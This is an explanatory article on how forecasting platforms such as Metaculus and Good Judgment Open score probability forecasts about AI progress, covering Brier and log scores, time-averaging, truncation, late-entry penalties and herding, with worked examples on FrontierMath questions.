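# Scoring rules, early warning and herding in forecasts about AI

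## Forecast questions, scores and what counts as an early warning

A forecasting platform is a website that publishes questions about future events, collects people's probabilities for the possible answers, and scores those probabilities once the outcome is known. A forecasting tournament works the same way, but has a set list of questions and often a cash prize. Many questions now concern artificial intelligence, such as what score the best model will reach on a test by a given date, or whether a company will raise its own rating of a model's risks. Policymakers and researchers use these forecasts partly as early warnings. How well the forecasts serve that purpose depends on the scoring, which affects what probabilities forecasters enter and when.

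The best-known forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2013 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes its methods. The project's public successor, Good Judgment Open, is a site where anyone can forecast. Metaculus, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, asks its users for probabilities and combines them into one figure. On prediction markets such as Kalshi (real money) and Manifold (play money), people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and readers take the share price as the probability.

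### One question from opening to resolution

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test for AI models, of several hundred original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher hours to solve. The best model then solved about 2% of the problems. Forecasters could enter and revise predictions until the question closed on 31 December 2025. Metaculus scheduled the resolution, when staff declare the answer and the scores become final, for the next day.

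Because the answer was a number, each forecaster spread probability over a range of possible scores. When 15 people had forecast, the median of their combined forecast was 65.7%, with half the probability between 52% and 78.5%. With 22 forecasters, the median on Metaculus was 42.4%. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%, and the best result at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Those figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reviews a separate survey in which 421 people gave a median answer of 40% to the same question.

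How much credit a crowd median of 42.4% deserves for landing close to an outcome of 40.7% depends on when the forecast was made. In January 2025 it would have predicted a steep climb from 24%, whereas in the last week of December it would have done little more than repeat the current score.

A yes/no example from Metaculus shows how individual entries turn into the crowd forecast. Three people forecast on a question that is open for five days:

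| Day | Alex | Bailey | Cedar | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | – | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% |

Alex enters 80% once, and it counts every day until Alex changes it. This is called a standing forecast. The crowd forecast, which Metaculus calls the Community Prediction, is the plain median of the standing forecasts in this example. On day 4 it falls from 60% to 50% because Bailey has withdrawn, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Someone watching the crowd forecast for signs of news could easily misread the drop.

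On live questions, Metaculus also weights the median toward recent entries. It numbers the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the ten newest entries carry about 43% of the total weight. A few people who react to an announcement can therefore shift the crowd forecast well before the others update theirs.

The forecast on a new question may come from very few people. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions on which the record was then 38.3%. At one early point, each of the seven answer ranges had a probability of 14.29%, or one seventh. A day later, the probability of a score from 55% to 65% was 45%, and the probability of a score below 50% or from 75% up was zero. The site labels both sets of numbers a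 crowd forecast.

### Scoring a probability

The simplest way to score forecasters would be to give them the probability they assigned to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the problem with this, using the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly reports 1/6, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80. Extending the example to 0% gives 0.83, the highest possible average. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not does best by calling it impossible. That would be ruinous for a warning system, since most warnings start as small probabilities.

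Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The two most common such rules can both be illustrated with Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), which set a deadline of 15 May 2025. The crowd forecast from 14 people was 18%, and the answer was No.

The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

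B = (p − o)²

where p is the probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower is better. The crowd's score was 0.18² = 0.032. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* illustrates. Good Judgment Open and much of the research literature add up the squared error for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes/no question (0.065 here) and puts permanent fence-sitting at 0.5. Brier scores from different places are comparable only after a check on which version each one uses.

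If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the report can't change. The rule is proper because the first term is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster minimizes the expected score only by reporting q. But someone who believes 30% and reports 20% raises their expected score by only 0.01, so a modest outside incentive can be enough to make a forecaster misreport slightly.

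The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

L = ln(p)

with p now meaning the probability of whatever happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The crowd had given 82% to No, and ln(0.82) = −0.198. Had a model reached 40% by the deadline, the score would have been ln(0.18) = −1.715.

The Brier and log scores diverge near certainty. If one forecaster says 99%, another says 99.9%, and both are wrong, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. If both are right, the second forecaster's log score is only 0.009 higher. A platform that uses the log score therefore heavily penalizes unwarranted certainty, including certainty that some AI development will not happen.

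Metaculus builds its two main scores on the log score. The Baseline score rescales it so that a 50% forecast on a yes/no question gets 0 and a perfect one gets +100:

Baseline = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

| Score for an 18% forecast | Answer No (what happened) | Answer Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.672 |
| Log (higher is better) | −0.198 | −1.715 |
| Baseline (higher is better) | +71 | −147 |

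Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible Baseline score is −897. The median Baseline score across all yes/no questions resolved up to November 2023 was +17.

The Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and each other forecaster's on the same question, times 100. Suppose the answer in the five-day example turns out to be Yes. On day 2, Alex's log score (−0.22) is 0.29 higher than Bailey's (−0.51) and 1.39 higher than Cedar's (−1.61), so Alex's Peer score is +84. Bailey gets +41 and Cedar −124. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, apart from rounding.

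Alex's forecast stays at 80%, but its Peer score changes from day to day. It earns +29 on day 1, when Bailey is the only other forecaster, and +139 on day 4, when Cedar is. The Peer score measures knowledge that the other forecasters lack, which is close to what a buyer of warnings wants. It also has a weakness that the Baseline score does not share. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a forecaster could raise their own score by entering bad forecasts from puppet accounts, which would make the crowd forecast worse.

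### What "early" can mean

Calling a forecast early can mean different things, as three hypothetical forecasters on the FrontierMath question show. The first enters a median of 10% on opening day and never updates it, so the forecast is early but useless. The second joins months late but raises the forecast the same evening a new record is announced, which is prompt updating. The third enters 40% in the first week, when the record is 2%, and so is right almost thirteen months before the question closes. This last gap is called lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of.

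A scoring rule can reward any one of these and ignore the others. For example, the 18% question opened and closed on the same day, 15 March 2025. Forecasters couldn't gain by entering before others or update their forecasts, so the score depended entirely on being right 61 days ahead.

Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give an example of the opposite problem, in which four people forecast a two-day question whose answer is Yes. The first score below is the Brier score (0 to 2 version) averaged over the days on which a person had a forecast. The second is the Accuracy Score from Cultivate Labs, whose software runs Good Judgment Open. It subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from the person's on each day and multiplies the result by the share of days on which the person took part. Lower is better for both scores.

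| Person | Day 1 | Day 2 | Average Brier | Accuracy Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.125 | −0.50 |
| 2 | – | 75% | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 1.125 | +0.50 |
| 4 | – | 25% | 1.125 | +0.25 |

Under the average Brier score, forecasting a day earlier doesn't improve a person's score. Over many questions it probably worsens it, since later forecasts draw on more information and there is no penalty for waiting. The Accuracy Score does reward early entry, but only for people who beat the median. Of the two people who were wrong, the one who entered a day earlier gets twice the penalty. Schuler and colleagues count this as a flaw. They argue that person 3 deserves to rank above person 4 because the first day was harder. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill, but a decision-maker who relied on the wrong forecast for two days instead of one might disagree.

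The IARPA tournament gave forecasters the strongest incentive to update promptly. IARPA added up Brier scores over time and across more than 200 questions, so each day a team left a stale probability in place worsened its total. Tetlock and colleagues describe the winner as whoever found the fastest ways to move probabilities toward 0 for events that did not happen and toward 1 for events that did, without incurring large penalties for false alarms. They also report that forecasters erred more by underreacting to news than by overreacting.

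Even a crowd that follows the news closely can give little advance warning. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 35% around the spring of 2026. Comments from traders betting on No put the current record at either 29% or about 40%, and several cited an analysis suggesting that existing methods would stall near 70%. Within months, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported a score of 87% on the benchmark's three lower tiers, though this was on a revised version of the test and the market counts only the original problems. A price of 35% was not a mistake, since events at that probability happen about a third of the time. But anyone who needed most of a year to prepare would have had to act on a probability that most people read as "probably not".

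### Herding

Herding means giving other people's forecasts too much weight, and one's own information too little, to forecast as accurately as possible. For example, a forecaster is herding if they have good evidence for 85% but enter 62% after seeing a crowd forecast of 60%.

Copying alone does not count as herding. A newcomer with no information of their own is right to rely on the crowd, and the scoring rewards them for it. Suppose a fourth person joins Alex, Bailey and Cedar on day 2 and copies the crowd forecast of 60%. The copier's Peer score is +27 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No, so they cannot lose even though they contributed nothing. Metaculus acknowledges that copying earns decent scores, and it hides the crowd forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

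Copying the crowd becomes a problem for a warning system when the person copying knows something the crowd doesn't. Evidence about what AI systems can do, called a capability signal, often reaches a few people first, such as an engineer who has watched an unreleased model work or a reader who has noticed an odd result in an appendix. If they believe 85% but enter 62%, the crowd forecast barely moves and may stay below the alarm threshold, the probability at which a decision-maker has agreed to act. The platform also shows one more forecaster in agreement. The Brier score does little to discourage this. Its expected penalty for entering 62% is only 0.053 on the 0-to-1 scale, a small penalty to weigh against the discomfort of being 25 points away from everyone else.

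## Time-averaged scores and the value of updating a day sooner

A Brier or log score applies to a single probability. Forecasters often enter several on a question that stays open for months, so the platform needs a rule for combining the scores. Most platforms use a time-averaged score, which is the average of the score over the time the question is open. Each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands, so a forecaster who learns something gains by updating sooner. But on questions that last a year or more, the gain from updating a day sooner is tiny.

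### How the average works

Metaculus illustrates the method with a yes/no question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. One forecaster skips day 1, enters 40% on day 2, raises it to 70% on day 3, leaves it unchanged on day 4 and raises it to 80% on day 5.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
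| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

Day 1 gets an imputed score of 0, the same as a 50% forecast would earn. On day 4 the 70% forecast still stands and earns another 49 points. Moving to 80% that day instead of on day 5 would have raised the average by about 4 points. Metaculus uses exact timestamps rather than whole days, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day. It also withdraws some predictions automatically, under rules it revised in June 2025, so a forecast does not always stand until its owner changes it.

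The time-averaged score on a question is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁S(p₁) + w₂S(p₂) + … + w₅S(p₅)

Here p₁ to p₅ are the forecasts on each day, S is the Baseline score for one day and each weight w is one fifth. Neither the forecaster nor the outcome can change the weights, so the expected total is highest when each day's expected score is highest. That happens when each day's forecast matches the forecaster's belief that day. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* extends the argument to continuous time by dividing the time a question is open into ever shorter intervals.

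The weights can be unequal, but the platform has to fix them in advance. If a platform averaged over entries instead of over time, a forecaster could wait until the outcome was nearly certain and enter 99% twenty times on the last day, which would outweigh any earlier mistakes.

### What a head start earns

Suppose a forecaster now believes that an event has probability p, but their standing forecast is still q. If they leave it alone, their expected Baseline score at any moment is

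100 × [p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1]

If they update, p replaces q inside the logarithms. The difference between the two is what they can expect to gain:

D = 100 × [p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Time-averaging multiplies D by the share of the time the question is open that the forecaster gains by updating now instead of later.

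A forecaster who believes 50% but has a standing forecast of 20% gains 132 points by updating if the answer is Yes and loses 68 if it is No. The expected gain is about 32 points if the new forecast stands for the question's whole life. On a one-year question, updating a week sooner adds an expected 32 × 7/365 = 0.62 points, and updating a day sooner adds 0.09.

| Standing forecast | New belief | Gain over the whole life | Gain from one week in a year | Gain from one day in a year |
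|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 32.2 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 90% | 53.1 | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| 35% | 50% | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 5% | 6.0 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The last row is the biggest problem for a warning system. If the probability of a dangerous development rises from 1% to 5%, a decision-maker would want to know at once, because the risk is now five times as high. But the forecaster gains less than a fifth as much from reporting that change as from reporting a rise from 20% to 50%.

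The third row shows how quickly the reward for moving further shrinks as a forecast approaches the forecaster's belief. Someone who believes 50% but moves only from 20% to 35% gives up 6.8 of the 32.2 points and keeps almost four fifths of the gain. Going halfway also gives up little under the Brier score.

Updating a day sooner earns more on a short question. Moving from 20% to 50% one day sooner earns about 1 point on a 30-day question and 0.03 points on a 1,000-day one.

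### The discoverer and the copier

Now suppose everyone forecasting a one-year question gives it 20%. With 265 days left, one forecaster finds evidence that justifies 50% and updates the same day. Others have no evidence of their own but copy the new forecast after various delays.

| Forecaster | Days at 50% | Expected gain in Baseline points |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | 265 | 23.4 |
| Copier, one day later | 264 | 23.3 |
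| Copier, one week later | 258 | 22.8 |
| Forecaster who never updates | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who copies the discoverer a day late earns 99.6% of the discoverer's score. If the discovery took a weekend of reading technical reports, the discoverer gets 0.09 extra points for that work. Market scoring rules, which reward people for how much they improve a shared forecast, would score the two very differently.

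Copying is easiest where forecasters can see one another's probabilities, as on Good Judgment Open. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* points out that a forecast of 100% from someone with a good record can reveal private information even without a comment. Where only the crowd forecast is visible, a copier has to wait until enough people have moved it.

The Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, gives the discoverer a larger gain, but only until the others update. If nobody else updates for the remaining 265 days, the discoverer can expect to gain about 16 Peer points. If everybody copies the forecast the next day, the expected gain is 0.06 points. The discoverer therefore scores best if nobody else finds out, whereas a warning system needs the news to spread.

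Some copying helps the crowd forecast, because it adds weight to a forecast that deserves it. But *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* argues that people who copy the crowd on many questions to pick up points tend not to come back and update. When the news changes, their old entries make the crowd forecast slower to reflect new information from others.

### Updating because time has passed

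Forecasters also need to update when nothing happens. If a question asks whether an event will occur by a deadline, each week that passes without it usually makes Yes less likely.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, and the same chance of happening on any given day if it hasn't happened yet. If it still hasn't happened with six months left, its probability is 29%, and with one month left, it is 6%. A forecaster who starts at 50% and follows this schedule can expect to score about 13 Baseline points more than one who stays at 50%. That is roughly 150 times what the discoverer gains over the copier by updating a day sooner, and it requires no information beyond the date.

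A high time-averaged score on deadline questions may therefore reflect regular updating more than early knowledge. Anyone who uses a leaderboard to pick forecasters for a warning system should check which of these the scores mainly reflect.

### Questions that resolve early

Some questions end before their scheduled closing date. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2030 and it happens in 2027, the answer is known three years early. Metaculus still averages over the full scheduled life and gives everyone a score of 0 for the days after the resolution. It calls this score truncation. (*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* uses "truncate" for the opposite practice, in which the average covers only the days before the resolution.)

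Consider two forecasters who enter 90% and 10% on the first day of a 1,000-day question and never change their forecasts:

| Forecast | Event on day 100 | Event on day 900 | No event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +8.5 | +76 | −232 |
| 10% | −23 | −209 | +85 |

The first forecaster is right in the first column, but only 100 of the 1,000 days are scored, so a daily score of +85 becomes 8.5. The gap between the two forecasters is 32 points if the event happens on day 100 and 285 if it happens on day 900. The score therefore separates good from bad forecasters least when the event comes soonest, even though people then have the least time to prepare. Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ because new users were puzzled by small scores for correct forecasts.

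Dropping truncation would make things worse, as Metaculus shows with an example about a worker who has a performance review this week. The worker has a 20% chance of failing the review and being fired on the spot, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast of being fired this year is 24% this week (20% + 80% × 5%) and 5% from then on. A dishonest forecaster could instead enter 99% this week and then drop to 5%.

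| Expected Baseline score | Honest forecast | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Without truncation | +36 | +68 |
| With truncation | +56 | +48 |

Without truncation, the first week's forecast determines the whole score if the worker is fired at once, but only 1/52 of it if the worker lasts the year. Because the early forecast has more weight when the answer is Yes than when it is No, a forecaster can expect a better score by exaggerating the chance of Yes. Truncation fixes the first week's weight at 1/52 in every case, so honest forecasting is the better strategy again.

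The incentive to exaggerate can be very large. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* takes a question that has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. Without truncation, the best first forecast is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the paper gives the best forecast as 99.86%. That figure comes from entering 1 instead of 0.01 in the paper's formula, and the correct answer is about 88%. Either way, a forecaster who thinks the event is very unlikely would score best by predicting that it will probably happen.

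Good Judgment Open scored forecasters this way when the paper came out in 2021. Good Judgment told the researchers that it had raised the problem with IARPA during the original tournament, but that the other participants voted against fixing it. The paper also describes a question on the site about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd forecast started too high and then fell, roughly as one would expect from the incentive. One question is thin evidence, and the paper does not suggest that anyone gamed the score on purpose. But anyone using the forecast as a warning would have seen a high early probability that came more from the scoring rule than from events in Thailand.

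Truncation is worth the lost reward because an early warning is useless if the scoring rule inflated it. Shorter questions can recover some of that reward. On a question scheduled to last 100 days, a 90% forecast that proves right on the last day earns the full 85 points instead of 8.5. A platform could ask a series of such questions about the same development, but a 100-day question cannot produce a warning a year ahead.

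### Do frequent updaters forecast better?

The arithmetic gives forecasters a reason to update often, but it doesn't show that those who do are more accurate. The best evidence on that question comes from the Good Judgment Project's four seasons of forecasting for IARPA, from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of the project's forecasters on 481 questions about world politics. These forecasters worked alone and could not see anyone else's predictions, so copying cannot explain the results.

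The average forecaster made only two forecasts per question, an initial one and one update, and a typical update moved the probability by 20 percentage points. To avoid measuring updating habits and accuracy on the same questions, the researchers split each person's questions into two halves and used the updating habits in one half to predict accuracy in the other. They did this for 50 random splits.

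They then split the forecasters at the median number of forecasts per question (1.6) and at the median update size (19 points). The table gives each group's average Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better).

| | Infrequent updates | Frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Large updates | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small updates | 0.394 | 0.292 |

People who made frequent, small updates did best by a wide margin. The two habits seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small updates tended to make accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than others, but their last forecasts were much better. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, whereas people who made small updates did not read more news than others.

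This does not mean that forecasters should make smaller updates. When Atanasov and colleagues simulated smaller updates for everyone, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Making updates 20% to 30% larger improved the final forecasts by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger updates, which fits the finding by Tetlock and colleagues that forecasters tended to underreact to news.

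A second test in the same study seems to point the other way. If a forecaster updates as probability theory requires, the squared changes in a forecast should add up, on average, to the uncertainty it started with, p(1 − p). For a forecast that starts at 20%, that total is 0.16. The forecasters who made large updates exceeded this benchmark by 0.074 on average, and those who made small ones by 0.006. One way to reconcile the two tests is that many large updates corrected bad first forecasts. In that case, the forecasters were right to make them, but would have moved less if their first forecasts had been better.

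Most of this evidence is correlational. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, stress that such correlations can help organizers find good forecasters but are less informative about how a forecaster can improve. Drawing on their review, *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) lists the frequency and size of updates among the best predictors of accuracy that do not require past scores.

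The closest thing to an experiment is the project's training course, which it gave to about half of its participants at random. The hour-long course covered base rates, combining sources and updating on news. Trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller, and Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the training's benefit to this change. But the project randomised only the training, not the size of updates. If the training also improved people's first forecasts, smaller updates could be a result of better judgement rather than its cause.

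One reason for caution in applying these results to AI is that the benefit of frequent updates may level off. Among 175 superforecasters (the project's name for its top 2%), who already averaged five forecasts per question, the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and no longer statistically significant.

The second is that most of the questions favored gradual updates. On 73% of the questions that the researchers could classify, timing mattered and the event did not happen, so forecasters gained by gradually moving toward No. On the remaining questions, which included those where something did change, the link between small updates and accuracy was less than a third as strong and was not statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues think their findings would hold in more volatile settings, but they name sports and drug trials as fields where a single event can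 justify a large shift. The same can happen with AI benchmarks. When o3 raised the FrontierMath record from about 2% to about a quarter of the problems, a forecaster who moved by only a few points would have been too slow.

Movement in the crowd forecast is harder still to interpret. Among 1,374 Metaculus questions resolved by March 2023, those whose crowd forecast moved more in the second half of the question's life tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.26. On the 33 AI questions in the Metaculus data the correlation was similar, at 0.28, but the sample was too small to rule out zero. Surprising news produces both large movements and bad early forecasts, so the correlation doesn't show that updating does harm. The Good Judgment study avoids this problem by comparing people who faced the same questions.

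### Attention or judgement

Because frequent updaters also follow the news more closely, a time-averaged score partly measures how much time forecasters have. A specialist who makes one excellent forecast in January and is then too busy to update it may finish behind someone with ordinary judgement who checks the site every morning. Metaculus acknowledges in its explanation of the scoring system that users who forget to update can score poorly for lack of time, which makes superior judgement harder to measure and reward.

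The defence of time-averaging is that it serves the people who read the forecasts. A score based on a single forecast works well for a contest in which everyone predicts at once, but Metaculus wants its probabilities to be accurate whenever someone looks them up. For that purpose, rewarding people for keeping their forecasts current is the right policy, even if it rewards diligence as well as insight.

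Metaculus has also proposed ways to measure judgement separately. One is to rank people only on the forecast they have standing when the hidden period ends and the crowd forecast appears, usually two or three days after a question opens. Another is to use the forecast standing when 10% of the question's life has passed, which gives people more time for research. Metaculus's spot scores now normally use the first approach.

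Either approach would identify people who see far ahead without requiring them to check the news every day. But the score would give them no reason to report anything they learned afterward. On a 1,000-day question scored at the 10% mark, an engineer who watched an unreleased model succeed on day 101 would gain no points by updating their forecast.

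## Penalties for entering late, and whether early or late days should count more

A time-averaged score needs a number for every day a question is open, including the days before a forecaster makes a first forecast. Platforms and researchers impute scores for those days in different ways, and their choice affects whether a forecaster with a half-formed view should enter it now or wait until the answer is clearer.

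### One question, two forecasters

Suppose a yes/no question is open for 100 days. Erin enters on day 1 and gives 60% to the outcome that eventually happens, then raises it to 80% on day 81. Lee enters on day 81, also at 80%. Their forecasts are identical for the last 20 days, but for the first 80 only Erin had a forecast, and it favored the correct outcome.

On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, a day at 60% costs 0.32 and a day at 80% costs 0.08, so Erin's average is (80 × 0.32 + 20 × 0.08) / 100 = 0.272. Lee's average depends on the imputed score, *a*:

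Lee's score = (80 × a + 20 × 0.08) / 100 = 0.8a + 0.016

Lee beats Erin whenever *a* is below 0.32, which is Erin's daily score in that period. The plain Brier score does not use *a*, because it averages only the days on which a person had a forecast.

| Rule | Score for a day without a forecast | Erin | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier | None (the average skips the day) | 0.272 | 0.080 |
| Mean daily Brier, if the crowd's scores average 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.272 | 0.216 |
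| Mean daily Brier, if the crowd's scores average 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.272 | 0.336 |
| Ignorance prior | 0.50 | 0.272 | 0.416 |
| Worst possible score | 2.00 | 0.272 | 1.616 |

Lower is better, so Lee wins in the top two rows and Erin in the other three.

### No penalty

Under the plain Brier score, waiting almost always improves a forecaster's score. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects a daily score of 2p(1 − p). That is 0.48 at 60% and 0.32 at 80%, so adding the early, uncertain days makes the average worse. The plain Brier score is still the usual measure in research. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 studies of forecasting skill, 19 of which used it, including the work that identified the superforecasters.

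The same arithmetic discourages people from entering hard questions at all. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that a forecaster protecting a good average should skip uncertain questions even if they know the exact probability. For example, someone with an average score of 0.18 should avoid every question they would put between 10% and 90%. Between 30% and 70%, an entry would worsen that average whatever happened. Early evidence of an AI development will often leave a well-informed person with a probability in those ranges.

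### The crowd's score

The mean daily Brier score fills each missing day with the average score of everyone who had a forecast that day. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a 2019 contest between systems that combined human and machine forecasts, gave individual latecomers the median score instead (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*). It paid prizes of $50 to $200 based on the resulting scores.

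The choice between mean and median can greatly change the penalty for a missed day. Suppose five people give the true outcome 80%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 1%. The last person's score of 1.96 pulls the mean up to 0.52, which is slightly worse than the score for a 50% forecast. The median is 0.18, so the penalty for being absent that day is almost three times as large under the mean.

Under either version, waiting helps people who expect to do worse than the typical forecaster. They also benefit as time passes, because the crowd usually improves as news comes in and absent forecasters get its score. Lee could beat Erin this way despite having no view for 80 days.

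If the crowd forecast is visible, though, copying it is better than waiting, at least when the platform imputes the mean score. Suppose four people forecast 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Their scores average 0.60 whichever way the question resolves, while a newcomer who enters their average forecast of 50% gets a better (lower) score of 0.50. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves this in general for a score measured against the average of the other forecasters' scores. The rule therefore gets people to forecast early, but many of them may add no new information.

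### Zero on a relative scale

Cultivate's Accuracy Score looks like a different approach, since it multiplies a person's result by the share of days on which they took part. In the 2020 note by Schuler and colleagues, the formula simplifies to

Accuracy Score = (1/T) × Σ (Bₜ − Mₜ)

where T is the number of days the question was open, Bₜ is the person's Brier score on day t, and Mₜ is the median score that day. The sum covers only the days on which the person had a forecast, so an absent day adds zero.

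A person's Accuracy Score is their score under the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's rule minus a constant. That rule takes their mean daily Brier score, with the median imputed for days without a forecast, and the constant is the average of the daily median scores over all T days. The constant is the same for everyone on the question, so subtracting it doesn't change the gaps between people. If the median score in the first 80 days is 0.25, Lee beats Erin by 0.056 under both rules.

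Metaculus also gives a score of 0 for each day before a forecaster's first forecast. A 0 matches a 50% forecast on the Baseline scale and the average performance of the other forecasters on the Peer scale. Metaculus advises anyone who expects to score above 0 to predict as early as possible. This applies to almost everyone on the Baseline scale, where honest forecasters can always expect at least 0, but on the Peer scale it applies only to those who think they can beat the other forecasters.

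Averaging relative scores over the questions a person chose to enter can also discourage them from entering questions where they expect to beat the crowd. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, entering 0% beats the crowd by only 0.005, which lowers a good average. A forecaster who correctly believes 20% when the crowd says 5% can still expect to gain only 0.045. They could therefore protect their average by not entering, even when they have good reason to think a danger is four times as likely as the crowd does. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them solves this, because any expected gain then raises the total.

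The paper also suggests treating everyone as having entered the crowd median on every question until they enter something else. Nobody could then improve their average by picking easy questions, and a bad median would worsen the scores of everyone who had failed to correct it. The drawback, as the paper notes, is that this does not reward first movers. Anyone who stays away still benefits when early forecasters improve the median.

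### An even split

Schuler and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a stricter rule that gives absent forecasters the score for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. With C answers, that score is 1 − 1/C, or 0.5 on a yes/no question. Waiting never improves a forecaster's expected score under this rule, because an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5 at worst on a yes/no question. In the Erin and Lee example, the rule reverses the plain Brier ranking, putting Erin (0.272) ahead of Lee (0.416).

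Erin's lead of 0.144 depends on having leaned the right way. Had the other outcome happened, the first 80 days would have put Erin 0.176 behind Lee. Someone who really believes 60% can therefore expect to gain only 0.016 by entering 80 days sooner. The gain is much larger for questions with an obvious answer:

| Honest belief | Expected gain per day from entering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
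| 80% | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.41 |
| 98% | 0.46 |

The expected gains are symmetric around 50%, so a belief of 2% earns as much as one of 98%. A forecaster who enters 2% on a far-fetched question on day 1 can expect to earn 23 times as much per day as one who has worked out that a seemingly 50/50 question is really 60/40. Most of the reward for early entry therefore goes to people who state what everyone already thinks. Their forecasts have some use in a warning system, since a rise from 2% to 10% is visible only if somebody has recorded the 2%. But the reward gives people little reason to study a question whose answer is in doubt.

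### The worst possible score

The harshest rule comes from the 2020 note by Schuler and colleagues, who run a forecasting platform at the University of St. Gallen. Their Quality Score gives absent forecasters a 2, the score for being certain and wrong. It also weights each day by the square root of its number, so later days count more:

Quality Score = Σ √t × Bₜ / Σ √t, with Bₜ = 2 on days without a forecast

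The Quality Score is meant to fix what its designers saw as a flaw in the Accuracy Score, which punishes a poor early forecast more than a poor late one. In their two-day example, the Quality Score gives 1.125 to the person who entered 25% on the first day and 1.487 to the person who entered it on the second.

No forecast can score worse than 2, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as not forecasting. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to enter 50% on every question as soon as it opens. In the 100-day example, that would improve Lee's Quality Score from 1.456 to 0.381 without adding any information. If many people did this, the crowd forecast on a new question would start near 50% whatever the evidence. A platform that wanted to warn about unlikely events would have to distinguish real 50% forecasts from placeholders before using any of them.

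### Coverage

Metaculus' older tournaments had a separate measure for lateness. A forecaster's coverage is the share of a question's life during which they had a forecast standing. Someone who enters halfway through and stays has 50%. Coverage across a tournament is the average over all its questions, with 0% for those the person skipped. The prize rule multiplied coverage by accuracy:

Take = coverage × e^score

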